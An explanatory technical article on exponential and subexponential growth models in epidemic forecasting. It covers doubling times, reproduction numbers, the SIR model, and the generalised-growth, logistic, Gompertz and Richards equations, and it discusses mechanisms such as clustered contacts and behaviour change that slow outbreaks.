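# Exponential and Subexponential Growth Assumptions in Epidemic Forecasting

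## Epidemic curves, growth rates and reproduction numbers

Epidemic forecasters estimate how many people an infectious disease will affect over the coming days, weeks or months. Health departments use these forecasts to plan hospital beds, staff and supplies, and need them most while case numbers are still rising and nobody knows when they will peak. At that stage, a forecaster may have little more than a short series of case counts. To predict next month's cases from those counts, the forecaster has to choose a curve and extend it.

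Forecasters usually assume exponential growth, in which cases multiply by the same factor in every equal interval. Under subexponential growth, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Forecasters often cannot tell the two apart from a few weeks of data. For example, given four weeks of reports from a hypothetical outbreak, a forecaster could fit both an exponential curve that doubles every eight days and a quadratic curve that rises with the square of time.

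| Week | Reported cases | Exponential curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 77 | 74 | 80 |
| 4 | 130 | 136 | 125 |
| 6 | | 456 | 245 |
| 8 | | 1,535 | 405 |

Both curves fit every weekly count to within six cases, which is within the scatter expected from chance alone. Four weeks later, the exponential forecast is nearly four times the quadratic one. Both forecasts use the same data, so the whole difference comes from the forecaster's assumption about growth. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) found that exponential forecasts became inaccurate within a few generations of infection even for simulated epidemics that grew only slightly more slowly than an exponential.

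### Incidence, doubling time and generation interval

Incidence is the number of new cases in a reporting period, such as a day or a week. An epidemic curve plots incidence over time. Cumulative incidence, C(t), is the total number of cases up to time t. In the table, incidence in week three is 77, and cumulative incidence at the end of that week is 21 + 43 + 77 = 141.

Both are counts of reported cases, not infections. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems with using reported cases to track infections. Health services miss some cases and report others late, daily counts fluctuate, and agencies may group cases over periods too long for the disease in question. The recorded dates are usually those of symptoms or reporting, which lag behind infection.

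The per-capita growth rate, C'/C, is the number of new cases per unit of time (C') divided by the number of cumulative cases (C). An outbreak with 200 cumulative cases and 20 new cases a day has a per-capita growth rate of 0.1 per day. If growth is exponential, the rate stays at 0.1, so the outbreak adds 200 cases a day when the total reaches 2,000. If growth is subexponential, the rate falls as cases accumulate, for example to 0.06 at 2,000 cases, when the outbreak adds 120 cases a day.

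*Exponential growth* (2020), a plain-language guide from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, explains that exponential growth is defined by how its speed keeps changing, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". An outbreak that goes from two cases to four in one month, then to eight in the next, is growing exponentially even though it is still tiny.

The doubling time, which is the time the case count takes to double, equals ln 2 / r for exponential growth at rate r, so a rate of 0.1 per day means a doubling every 6.9 days. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) bases its early projections on the formula C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/td), where td is the doubling time. With 50 initial cases and a doubling time of seven days, the formula gives 800 cases after four weeks. With a doubling time of six days it gives about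 1,270, so a one-day difference raises the projection by nearly 60%, even when the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. The quadratic curve in the table has no single doubling time, since incidence takes about six days to double from its week-one level and about two weeks from its week-four level.

The generation interval is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If someone catches a disease on 1 March and passes it to one person on 4 March and another on 8 March, the generation intervals are three and seven days, with a mean of five. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, collect typical means of three to five days for influenza, about a week for pneumonic plague, about two weeks for measles, smallpox and Ebola, and around four years for HIV/AIDS.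 People rarely know when they were infected, so epidemiologists often substitute the serial interval, the time between the first symptoms of one person and those of someone they infect. Milando and colleagues caution that the serial interval is an unbiased substitute only when researchers estimate it with suitable methods.

Generation intervals are the natural unit of time for an outbreak. Three weeks of data cover four or more generations of influenza transmission but barely one and a half of Ebola, so a forecaster with three weeks of Ebola data knows very little about the shape of the curve.

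### Reproduction numbers

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If the first ten cases in a new population infect 25 people between them, the estimate of R0 is 2.5. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and tends to die out if it is below 1.

Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the pathogen's biology, that researchers rarely measure it directly, and that the reported value depends on the model used. R0 also doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads over time. Two diseases can both have an R0 of 2 while one has a generation interval of four days and the other of fourteen. After eight weeks, a single case of the faster disease has led to about 16,000 new cases in the fourteenth generation, while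 a single case of the slower disease has led to 16 in the fourth.

The effective reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects at a given time in the outbreak, when some people may already be immune or may have changed their habits. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, give its simplest version as R0 × S/N, the basic reproduction number multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible (S people out of N). If R0 is 2.5, the effective number is 1.5 when 40% of people are immune and 1 when 60% are immune, at which point the outbreak stops growing. Huang and Morris add that this formula leaves out changes in contact rates and the effects of measures such as distancing, which can change the number just as much.

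Epidemiologists estimate one of two versions of the effective reproduction number from incidence. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend the instantaneous version for real-time work. It divides today's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier infections, where each day's weight is the probability that a generation interval lasts from that day to today. Suppose half of all transmissions happen one day after infection and half after two days, with 60 infections yesterday and 40 the day before. The weighted sum is 50, so 75 new infections today give a value of 1.5. The case version follows everyone infected on a given day and counts the infections they go on to cause, so it needs data from after that day. The two versions can differ on the same date, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless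 the report states which version it uses.

### Why the SIR model grows exponentially at first

Exponential growth is more than a convenient curve, because it follows from the standard model of how infection spreads. The SIR model sorts a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infectious people, who can pass it on, and removed people, who have recovered or died. Let S, I and R be the fractions of the population in each group. In the notation of Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, the model is

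dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate is γ, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. The term βSI is incidence as a fraction of the population. It is a product because the model assumes homogeneous mixing, meaning that an infectious person is equally likely to meet anyone.

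At the start of an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation for I becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

The infectious group now grows in proportion to its own size, so I(t) = I(0)e^(rt), with r = β − γ. Incidence is roughly βI at this stage, so it grows at the same rate. Each new case encounters the same almost fully susceptible population as the case before it, so twice as many cases produce twice as many new ones.

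With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 per day, an infectious person infects 0.3 people a day for five days, so R0 = β/γ = 1.5. The growth rate is 0.1 per day and the doubling time is 6.9 days. Because R0 also equals 1 + r/γ, a forecaster can calculate the reproduction number from a measured growth rate. This formula assumes that generation intervals vary widely around their mean, as they do in the SIR model. If every interval were exactly T days long, the right formula would be R0 = e^(rT), as *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* sets out, and with T = 5 the same growth rate would give 1.65.

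The approximation fails as the susceptible group shrinks. Once 10% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate in this example is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.07 per day and the doubling time is ten days. Once a third has caught it, growth stops. *Understanding apparently non-exponential outbreaks* (Champredon and Earn, 2016) remarks that even the textbook model is strictly exponential only for an instant. But when one person in a thousand has caught the disease, the growth rate is 0.0997 instead of 0.1, a difference no one could detect in case counts. The basic SIR model therefore cannot explain an outbreak that slows markedly after reaching only a small fraction of the population.

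More elaborate models of this kind also start with exponential growth. The SEIR model adds a group of exposed people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on. Ma shows that it too settles into exponential growth while nearly everyone is susceptible, but at a lower rate of about 0.078 per day instead of 0.1, given the same β and γ and an average latent period of one day. Ma then ran a simulation of such an epidemic that included chance, in a population of 10,000, and fitted exponential curves to longer and longer stretches of it, all starting in week one. The estimated growth rate varied erratically for the shortest stretches, then fell steadily as the stretch lengthened towards the peak in week 13. Forecasters have the same problem when they choose a fitting window, the stretch of the case series used for the estimate. Chance strongly affects estimates from a short window, while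 a long window includes weeks when growth has already slowed. Ma knows of no reliable rule for choosing the window.

### Growth on a logarithmic axis

There is a quick way to look for exponential growth by eye. Plot the case count on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and leave time on an ordinary horizontal axis. This is a semi-logarithmic plot. Taking logarithms of C(t) = C(0)e^(rt) gives

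ln C(t) = ln C(0) + rt

which is a straight line with slope r. A slope of 0.25 per day corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.25, or 2.8 days. Under subexponential growth the per-capita rate falls, so the slope falls with it and the line bends downwards.

In the table, the logarithm of the exponential curve rises by 0.61 every week, while the logarithm of the quadratic curve rises by 0.81 between weeks one and two, then by 0.58, then by 0.45. The logarithm of the reported cases rises by 0.72, 0.58 and 0.52, so its line bends slightly, but a few more cases in week one would straighten it and a few fewer would bend it more. Chowell and Viboud therefore call growth exponential only if the line stays straight over several consecutive disease generations.

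A clear bend in the plot shows that growth in reported cases has slowed, but the plot alone can't show why. Champredon and Earn note that an overstretched surveillance system may record a smaller share of cases as the number rises, which bends the line even if infections are growing exponentially. Chance can also bend it in the first weeks, when an outbreak might still die out.

### Models, forecasts and scenarios

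The SIR model is mechanistic, meaning that it represents infection passing between people or groups and derives the shape of the case curve from that process. A phenomenological model describes the curve's shape directly, without representing transmission. The generalised-growth equation, C' = rC^p, and the logistic equation, C' = rC(1 − C/K), are both phenomenological. *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* states that researchers usually use mechanistic models to compare interventions and phenomenological models to forecast, but that most real models mix the two.

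A phenomenological curve has few parameters and is quick to fit, but no part of it represents schools or vaccines, so it can't show what closing schools or distributing vaccines would do. A mechanistic model can, provided its mechanism is right. Modellers who fit an SIR model to early data also assume exponential growth, even if they don't explicitly choose it. Chowell and Viboud point out that the model can project nothing else until susceptible people start to run short, unless the modeller adds an intervention or a change in behaviour.

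The meaning of a projected number also depends on whether it was intended as a forecast or a scenario projection. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, define a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will probably happen, which includes uncertainty about people's behaviour and about policy. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually with no claim about how likely those conditions are. The most common condition is that nothing changes, and Brouwer and colleagues call the result a status quo projection.

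Runge and colleagues argue that if modellers cover the important possibilities with scenarios and assign a probability to each, the weighted combination of the projections is a proper forecast. Suppose the projections are 1,500 cases next month if people carry on as they are and 400 if they cut their contacts, and the modellers give these scenarios probabilities of 25% and 75%. The forecast then has a mean of 675 cases, so the modellers did not expect the 1,500 in the status quo projection.

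Brouwer and colleagues regard exponential status quo projections as generally unreliable beyond two weeks, because real outbreaks quickly depart from the curve. Public discussion tends to repeat the projected number without the condition that current conditions continue, which makes a high projection hard to judge afterwards, as with the much-criticised projections for Ebola in 2014. If cases come in far below a status quo projection, people may have changed their behaviour, in which case the projection may have been sound under its assumptions. Alternatively, growth may have been subexponential from the start, in which case the projection would have been too high even if nothing had changed.

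## The competing growth equations

A forecaster who doubts that growth will stay exponential must decide how the per-capita growth rate, C'/C, will change as cumulative cases, C, rise. Under exponential growth the rate stays constant. Under generalised growth it falls by the same proportion each time cumulative cases double. Under logistic growth it falls linearly with cumulative cases, and under Gompertz growth it falls linearly with their logarithm.

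Suppose cumulative cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day when the total is 100 and 0.05 per day when it is 1,000. The logistic, Gompertz and generalised growth equations can all match both rates, but the exponential equation can't because its rate is constant. Under the logistic equation, the rate falls linearly with cumulative cases and reaches zero at 1,900, where the outbreak ends. Incidence has already peaked, at 950 cases. Under the Gompertz equation, the rate falls by the same amount with each tenfold rise in cases, so the outbreak ends at 10,000. Under generalised growth, each tenfold rise halves the rate, so it is still 0.025 per day at 10,000 cases and never reaches zero, which means the outbreak has no final size.

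In *Continuous growth models in terms of generalized logarithm and exponential functions*, Martinez, González and Terçariol (2008) sort the standard models of population growth by per-capita rate in this way. Epidemiologists adapted several of these models by replacing the population with cumulative cases, C, and the largest population an environment can support with the final size of the epidemic, K. Multiplying a rate in the table by C gives the model's equation for incidence.

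| Model | Per-capita growth rate, C'/C | Cumulative cases when incidence peaks | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | no peak | none |
| Generalised growth | rC^(p−1) | no peak | none |
| Logistic | r(1 − C/K) | K/2 | K |
| Gompertz | b ln(K/C) | K/e, about 0.37K | K |
| Richards | r[1 − (C/K)^a] | K/(1 + a)^(1/a) | K |
| Generalised logistic | rC^(p−1)(1 − C/K) | pK/(1 + p) | K |
| Generalised Richards | rC^(p−1)[1 − (C/K)^a] | K[p/(p + a)]^(1/a) | K |

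### Solving the generalised-growth equation

The exponential equation, C' = rC, has the solution C(t) = C(0)e^(rt), which rises without limit. Viboud and colleagues borrowed a more flexible equation from demography:

C' = rC^p

The deceleration parameter p normally lies between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives exponential growth, and p = 0 gives constant incidence. In the example above, a tenfold rise in cases halves the rate, so 10^(p−1) = 0.5 and p is about 0.70.

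To solve the equation for p below 1, first move everything that involves C to the left:

C^(−p) dC = r dt

Then integrate both sides:

C^(1−p)/(1 − p) = rt + constant

At t = 0 the left side is C(0)^(1−p)/(1 − p), so that is the constant. Multiplying through by 1 − p and taking the root gives

C(t) = [C(0)^(1−p) + (1 − p)rt]^(1/(1−p))

*Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (Braun and Ge, 2025) omits the exponent on C(0) when it gives the solution, so at t = 0 its formula gives the wrong starting value unless C(0) is 1. Its formula for the logarithm of C is correct.

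The solution is easier to read with m = 1/(1 − p):

C(t) = [C(0)^(1/m) + rt/m]^m

Once the outbreak is well under way, the starting term hardly matters and cumulative cases grow like t^m. Incidence, the derivative of C(t), grows like t^(m−1). With p = 0.5, m is 2, so cumulative cases are quadratic in time and incidence is linear. For example, if C(0) = 100 and r = 1, then C(t) = (10 + t/2)^2 and incidence is 10 + t/2, which gives 10 cases a day at the start, 15 on day 10 and 20 on day 20.

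With p = 2/3, cumulative cases grow cubically and incidence grows quadratically, like the curve fitted to the four weeks of reports in the previous section. If p is between 0 and 0.5, incidence still rises, but by less each day. Viboud and colleagues defined m as a whole number, but the solution holds for any p below 1. With p = 0.6, cumulative cases grow like t^2.5.

Growth becomes exponential as p approaches 1. If g is the per-capita rate at the start, the solution is the same as

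C(t) = C(0)(1 + gt/m)^m

This is the formula for compound interest, and it approaches C(0)e^(gt) as m increases. The exponent m is 1,000 when p is 0.999 and undefined when p is exactly 1, so Braun and Ge expect p to be difficult to estimate near 1.

Incidence rises indefinitely for every p above 0 and up to 1, though more slowly when p is lower. A forecaster can therefore use exponential or generalised growth to project the ascending phase, but not to predict a peak date or a final size.

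### Doubling times

Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, a guide to software for fitting these models, define doubling times as the gaps between the moments when cumulative cases reach two, four, eight and more times their starting value. Under generalised growth, the solution above gives the time to go from C to 2C as

C^(1−p)(2^(1−p) − 1)/[(1 − p)r]

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The factor is 1.07 for p = 0.9, 1.41 for p = 0.5 and 2 for p = 0. The next table applies the formula to outbreaks that all start with 100 cumulative cases and ten new cases a day.

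| p | r | Days from 100 to 200 cases | Days from 200 to 400 | Days from 400 to 800 | Days from 800 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The first doubling takes 6.9 days with p = 1 and 7.2 days with p = 0.9, a difference that would be hard to see in real counts. The fourth doubling takes almost two days longer with p = 0.9 than with p = 1.

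Viboud and colleagues give a simpler rule for later times. The per-capita rate falls like m/t, so the doubling time grows in proportion to t(ln 2)/m. This rule assumes the current rate holds, but the rate keeps falling, so the estimate is somewhat too short. At 1,600 cases in the p = 0.5 outbreak, the rate is 0.025 per day, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.025, or 27.7 days, but the outbreak takes 33 days to reach 3,200.

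### When p is above 1

Viboud and colleagues leave out values of p above 1, for which the per-capita rate rises as cases accumulate and each doubling takes less time than the last. With p = 2 and the same start of 100 cases and ten new cases a day, the first doubling takes five days, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The infinitely many doubling times add up to ten days, so the curve reaches infinity on day ten.

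In general the solution reaches infinity at

t = C(0)^(1−p)/[(p − 1)r]

which equals 1/[(p − 1)g], where g is again the starting per-capita rate. With g = 0.1 per day, that is day 20 for p = 1.5 and day 100 for p = 1.1. No real outbreak can follow such a curve for long. Braun and Ge note that growth faster than exponential can occur temporarily, but that the important applications usually have p below 1.

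### The units of r

In the table of doubling times, r ranges from 0.1 to 10 although all four outbreaks start at the same speed, because the units of r change with p. Incidence is in cases per day and C^p is in cases^p, so r has to be in cases^(1−p) per day, as *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2016) states. It is a rate per day only when p = 1, and when p = 0 it is the number of new cases per day. Viboud and colleagues had labelled it "1/time" for every p.

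In the generalised-growth model, the per-capita growth rate at C cases is rC^(p−1), so values of r from fits with different p can't be compared directly. Chowell (2017), in *Fitting dynamic models to epidemic outbreaks with quantified uncertainty*, fitted the model to the first 15 weeks of the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone and obtained r = 0.81 and p = 0.48. The per-capita rate in this fit is 0.81/C^0.52, which falls from 0.46 at three cases, where the series starts, to 0.07 at 100 cases. With an exponential rate of 0.81, cases would more than double in every unit of time. To compare two outbreaks, a forecaster should calculate rC^(p−1) for each at the same number of cases.

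Under-reporting also changes r when p is below 1. If a health service records a constant fraction of all cases, p is the same in the reports as in the true numbers, but r is multiplied by that fraction to the power 1 − p. Recording a quarter of cases therefore halves r when p = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged when growth is exponential (p = 1).

### Logistic growth

The logistic equation, C' = rC(1 − C/K), multiplies exponential growth by the share of the final size that is still to come. Its solution is

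C(t) = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)), with A = (K − C(0))/C(0)

While C is far below K, it grows almost exponentially, and in the long run it levels off at K. Incidence is proportional to C(1 − C/K) and peaks at rK/4 when C = K/2. The epidemic curve is symmetrical about this peak.

Tsoularis (2001), in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, goes through an argument of Lotka's for this equation. Suppose that incidence depends only on C, so that C' = f(C). With no cases there is no growth, so f(0) = 0, and near zero

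f(C) ≈ f'(0)C + f''(0)C²/2

Keeping only the first term gives exponential growth with r = f'(0). Keeping both terms, with f''(0) = −2r/K, gives the logistic equation. *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* (Ma, Dushoff and colleagues, 2013) likewise describes exponential and logistic growth as the first- and second-order approximations to the rising phase of the SIR model.

The generalised-growth equation, dC/dt = rC^p, cannot be derived from a Taylor expansion around C = 0 when p is between 0 and 1, because C^p is infinitely steep there. Its per-capita rate, rC^(p−1), increases without limit as C approaches zero. The model needs a starting count above zero, and its per-capita rate falls from that count onwards. The logistic per-capita rate is still 99% of r when cumulative cases reach 1% of K, so a logistic curve can match a marked slowdown in the first few hundred cases only if K is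 small.

*Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for community case transmission* (2020) derives the doubling time and finds that it lengthens as the outbreak goes on. In terms of the share of the final size already reached, x = C/K, it is

(1/r) ln[2(1 − x)/(1 − 2x)]

With r = 0.1 per day, the next doubling takes 7.0 days when C is 1% of K, 8.1 days at 10%, 11 days at 25% and 18 days at 40%, and C can no longer double once it reaches K/2.

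A logistic curve of cumulative cases always has a final size, K, and new cases peak if the curve starts below K/2. A forecaster who fits one to an outbreak that is still growing exponentially will get a value for K, even though early counts contain little information about it.

### Gompertz growth and its resemblance to generalised growth

In the Gompertz model the per-capita rate decays exponentially with time. Bürger, Chowell and Lara-Diaz (2019), in *Comparative analysis of phenomenological growth models applied to epidemic outbreaks*, write it as

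C' = rCe^(−bt)

Dividing by C and integrating gives

ln C(t) = ln C(0) + (r/b)(1 − e^(−bt))

As t increases, the last exponential approaches zero and C approaches K = C(0)e^(r/b). Subtracting ln C(t) from ln K gives ln(K/C) = (r/b)e^(−bt). The per-capita rate, re^(−bt), therefore equals b ln(K/C), which is a straight line in ln C with slope −b. Tsoularis starts from this second form and uses r for the parameter that Bürger and colleagues call b, so r can mean different things in two published fits of the same model.

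Gompertz incidence peaks when cumulative cases reach K/e, about 37% of the final size K, and falls more slowly than it rose. Bürger and colleagues compared a Gompertz curve with a logistic curve that had the same initial number of cases (ten), initial incidence and final size (1,000). With their parameters, the logistic curve peaks at 250 cases per unit of time and the Gompertz curve at 79. Yet the two can be hard to tell apart on real data. *First Principles Attempt to Unify some Population Growth Models* (2016) reports that both describe the growth of a yeast population satisfactorily.

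Generalised growth with p near 1 looks much like Gompertz growth at first. Let g again be the per-capita rate at the start. Under generalised growth the rate is

g(C/C(0))^(−(1−p)) = g e^(−(1−p) ln(C/C(0)))

For a small exponent, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so the rate is approximately

g − (1 − p)g ln(C/C(0))

This approximation is linear in ln C, so it is a Gompertz rate with b = (1 − p)g. It holds while (1 − p) ln(C/C(0)) is well below 1.

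If p = 0.9 and growth starts at g = 0.1 per day with 100 cases, the generalised-growth rate at 1,000 cases is 0.079 per day and the matching Gompertz rate is 0.077. At 10,000 cases, the rates are 0.063 and 0.054. The difference becomes large only later. The Gompertz outbreak stops at about 2.2 million cases, while the generalised-growth rate at that size is still 0.037 per day, which doubles cases roughly every 19 days.

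A good fit of either model also does not show what caused the slowdown. Chowell and colleagues show that the generalised-growth curve is the same as an exponential curve whose rate falls with time, as r/[C(0)^(1−p) + (1 − p)rt]. The same curve could therefore describe growth that slowed because cases accumulated or because time passed.

### Richards growth and the combined models

The logistic peak at exactly K/2 is a severe restriction, since many epidemic curves are lopsided. The Richards model, which its inventor used for plant growth, adds an exponent a:

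C' = rC[1 − (C/K)^a]

The solution is

C(t) = K/(1 + [(K/C(0))^a − 1]e^(−art))^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the logistic model. Incidence peaks when cumulative cases reach K/(1 + a)^(1/a), which is 0.63K for a = 3 and moves towards K as a increases. As a approaches zero, this value approaches K/e and, if the product ar stays fixed, the curve approaches a Gompertz curve.

That condition makes r misleading when a is small. Ma and colleagues point out that K then contributes to the early growth rate, which makes r hard to estimate, so they instead estimate the actual initial rate, r[1 − (C(0)/K)^a]. For example, with a = 0.01, ten initial cases and K = 10,000, an initial growth rate of 0.1 per day requires r = 1.5 per day. Here r has the right units but is 15 times the observed rate.

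Logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves all start close to exponential when the final size is large enough, with a caveat for Gompertz growth, whose rate starts to fall at once. The generalised logistic model combines slowing from the outset with a final size:

C' = rC^p(1 − C/K)

Tsoularis traces a wider version of this equation to Blumberg, who used it for populations and the growth of organs. Incidence peaks at pK/(1 + p), so the peak comes at half the final size for p = 1 and at a third for p = 0.5. Bürger and colleagues note that the equation has no explicit algebraic solution for general p between 0 and 1, so forecasters solve it numerically. There is a simple formula for p = 0.5:

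C(t) = K tanh²(rt/(2√K) + artanh √(C(0)/K))

Bürger and colleagues lowered p step by step with r = 1, C(0) = 10 and K = 1,000, and found that the peak came later and lower. Lowering p from 1 to 0.5 reduces peak incidence from 250 to 12 and delays the peak from t = 4.6 to t = 35. Part of this change occurs because the units of r depend on p, so keeping r at 1 also cuts the starting incidence from 9.9 to 3.1. Raising r to 3.16 restores the original starting incidence, and the peak for p = 0.5 is then 38 at t = 11, still much later and lower than the logistic peak at p = 1.

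Adding the exponent p to the Gompertz model gives C' = rC^p e^(−bt). With r and b unchanged, a lower p makes the outbreak peak earlier and reduces its final size. The factor e^(−bt) shrinks at the same rate however many cases there are, so an outbreak that grows more slowly accumulates fewer cases before growth fades.

The generalised Richards model has both exponents:

C' = rC^p[1 − (C/K)^a]

The parameter p controls how growth slows from the start, and a controls how sharply it brakes as C approaches K. The model has no simple solution in general. Incidence peaks at K[p/(p + a)]^(1/a), which follows from a formula of Tsoularis's for a still wider equation:

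C' = rC^p[1 − (C/K)^a]^δ

*Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates*, a study of the 2022 mpox outbreak in Europe, points out that most of the other models are special cases of this one. Setting δ = 0 gives the generalised growth model, and δ = 1 gives the generalised Richards model. With δ = 1, setting p = 1 gives the Richards model, and setting a = 1 gives the generalised logistic model.

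With this extra flexibility, different parameters can produce similar features. A peak at K/2 could come from p = 1 and a = 1, or from p = 0.5 and a of about 2.7. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that a noise-free incidence curve would still determine the parameters of the generalised Richards model, as long as a and K are positive. A few weeks of real counts from before the peak give much less information about K and a, which mainly affect the curve later.

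All the models with a final size also assume that the outbreak has at most one peak. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* warns that the generalised logistic model can put the peak too early and make the outbreak too short. The model typically produces one rise and one decline, unless an outside influence such as seasonal changes in contact drives cases up again. It cannot produce a second wave once cumulative cases near K, so a forecaster who expects one has to add it separately.

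## Why an outbreak can grow more slowly than exponentially

The SIR model's early exponential growth depends on each new case having as many susceptible contacts as the cases before it. Growth can slow while only a tiny share of the population has caught the disease, either because later cases have fewer susceptible people around them or because people reduce their contacts as the outbreak goes on. Overstretched reporting can also slow the growth in reported cases, but the causes below slow the infections themselves.

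### Clustered contacts

Suppose people live on a square grid and have contact only with their neighbours to the north, south, east and west. One person falls ill, and every case infects all its susceptible neighbours one generation later. The first four generations have 4, 8, 12 and 16 new cases. The outbreak grows only at its edge, because everyone further in has already had the disease. The edge lengthens in proportion to time, so incidence grows linearly and cumulative cases grow as t². If people's contacts never overlapped, each case after the first would infect three others, and the first four generations would have 4, 12, 36 and 108 new cases.

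The length of the edge is proportional to the square root of the area inside it, so incidence on the grid is proportional to C^0.5. This is the generalised-growth equation with p = 0.5.

Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015), in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, proposed such a wave to explain local Ebola outbreaks. Severely ill patients tend to stay at home or in hospital, where they mostly infect the people who care for them. But the explanation works only if long-distance infections are rare. In a small-world network, where most contacts are local and a few random links join distant people, even a tiny share of long links can make growth exponential. An infection that crosses a long link can start a new patch, which grows and starts further patches. Local outbreaks that grow subexponentially can add up to near-exponential national growth in the same way.

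Chowell and colleagues (2016) simulated a milder form of clustering. They placed people in households of five and grouped them into communities of 25, 45 or 65 households (125 to 325 people). They set the household reproduction number at 2.0 and the community reproduction number at 0.7, following an earlier Ebola model, and compared the results with exponential growth at a fixed reproduction number of 2.7. Across 200 simulation runs, growth became subexponential within the first few generations for every community size, and was slowest in the smallest communities. The first case in a household of five has only four people at home to infect, and the next case there has at most three.

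Epidemic growth on a network also depends on how quickly infection passes along each link. In *Degree-dependent and distance-dependent contact rates*, Benjert, Komjáthy and colleagues (2026) model a network in which infection passes more slowly between people who live far apart or have many contacts. They simulated outbreaks on the friendship network of about 107,000 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing website. Without this slowing, cases grew faster than exponentially. Reducing transmission along long links and through well-connected people could slow growth substantially, and in theory growth on the same network can range from faster than exponential down to polynomial.

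Benjert and colleagues suggest that this is why waves of the same pandemic can differ. They cite statistical tests that classed India's first COVID-19 wave as polynomial and its second as faster than exponential, although the underlying network was presumably much the same. Their model leaves out recovery, so it is better evidence of what kinds of growth are possible than of what happened in any particular wave. Still, it gives forecasters a reason not to reuse p from an earlier wave.

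### Changes in behaviour

If people cut their contacts once, by a fixed amount, an outbreak that is still growing goes back to exponential growth at a lower rate. For growth to stay subexponential, transmission has to keep falling. Chowell and colleagues (2016) represented this in an SIR model with the transmission rate

β(t) = β₀[(1 − φ)e^(−qt) + φ]

The rate starts at β₀ and declines towards φβ₀, faster for larger q. They set φ = 1/R0, so that the effective reproduction number approaches 1. While almost everyone is susceptible, the number of infectious people then follows

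dI/dt = (β₀ − γ)e^(−qt)I

This is the Gompertz equation with I in place of C. The number of infectious people therefore levels off, and incidence stays roughly constant until susceptible people start to become scarce.

Chowell and colleagues simulated outbreaks that began with one case in a population of 100 million and an R0 of 2. In generation g the reproduction number is about 1 + e^(−qg), so with q = 0.2 it falls from 2 to 1.45 in four generations. Growth was subexponential for every q above zero that they tried.

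The end point, a reproduction number of exactly 1, is a modeling assumption, and real populations have no obvious reason to stop there. Cases fall if people reduce their contacts further, and exponential growth resumes at a lower rate if they stop sooner.

### Non-random mixing

The third simulation by Chowell and colleagues (2016) drops the SIR model's assumption of homogeneous mixing by making incidence equal to

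β₀SI^α/N

Here S and I are numbers of people and N is the population. Mixing is homogeneous when α = 1. When α is below 1, doubling the number of infectious people less than doubles incidence, as would happen if infectious people shared many of their contacts. The reproduction number is then about R0 × I^(α−1), so it falls as the outbreak grows.

Values of α just below 1 were enough to bend the curve on a semi-logarithmic plot. With R0 = 2 and α = 0.95, a single case leads to about 260 new cases in the tenth generation, compared with 1,024 under exponential growth.

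If nobody recovered, I would equal C and this model would have the same early growth as the generalised-growth equation with p = α. The exponent summarises the effect of uneven mixing without representing who meets whom, so it explains less than the household model, even though both produce similar curves.

### Differences in risk

In *Modeling sub-exponential epidemic growth dynamics through unobserved individual heterogeneity* (2024), Yan and Chowell derive the generalised-growth curve from differences between people. They use a frailty model, taken from survival statistics, that multiplies each person's rate by an unobserved factor z.

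Suppose first that every case causes new infections at the same constant rate r. The probability that a case has not yet caused one by time t is e^(−rt). Cumulative cases starting from a single case are e^(rt), which is 1 divided by that probability. Yan and Chowell then let the rate be zr, where z has a mean of 1 and a variance of v. If z follows a gamma distribution, the average probability becomes (1 + vrt)^(−1/v), and dividing 1 by it gives

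C(t) = (1 + vrt)^(1/v)

For v between 0 and 1, this is the generalised-growth curve with p = 1 − v and C(0) = 1. For example, a variance of 0.5 gives quadratic growth.

The last division is doubtful, although it is correct when everyone is alike. Variation in infectiousness does not slow an outbreak by itself. If each new case's infectiousness, z, were drawn at random from the same distribution, every generation would have the same average z, and growth would on average stay exponential. For growth to slow, later cases must be less infectious than earlier ones, as can happen when people at high risk catch the disease first and pass it to people at lower risk.

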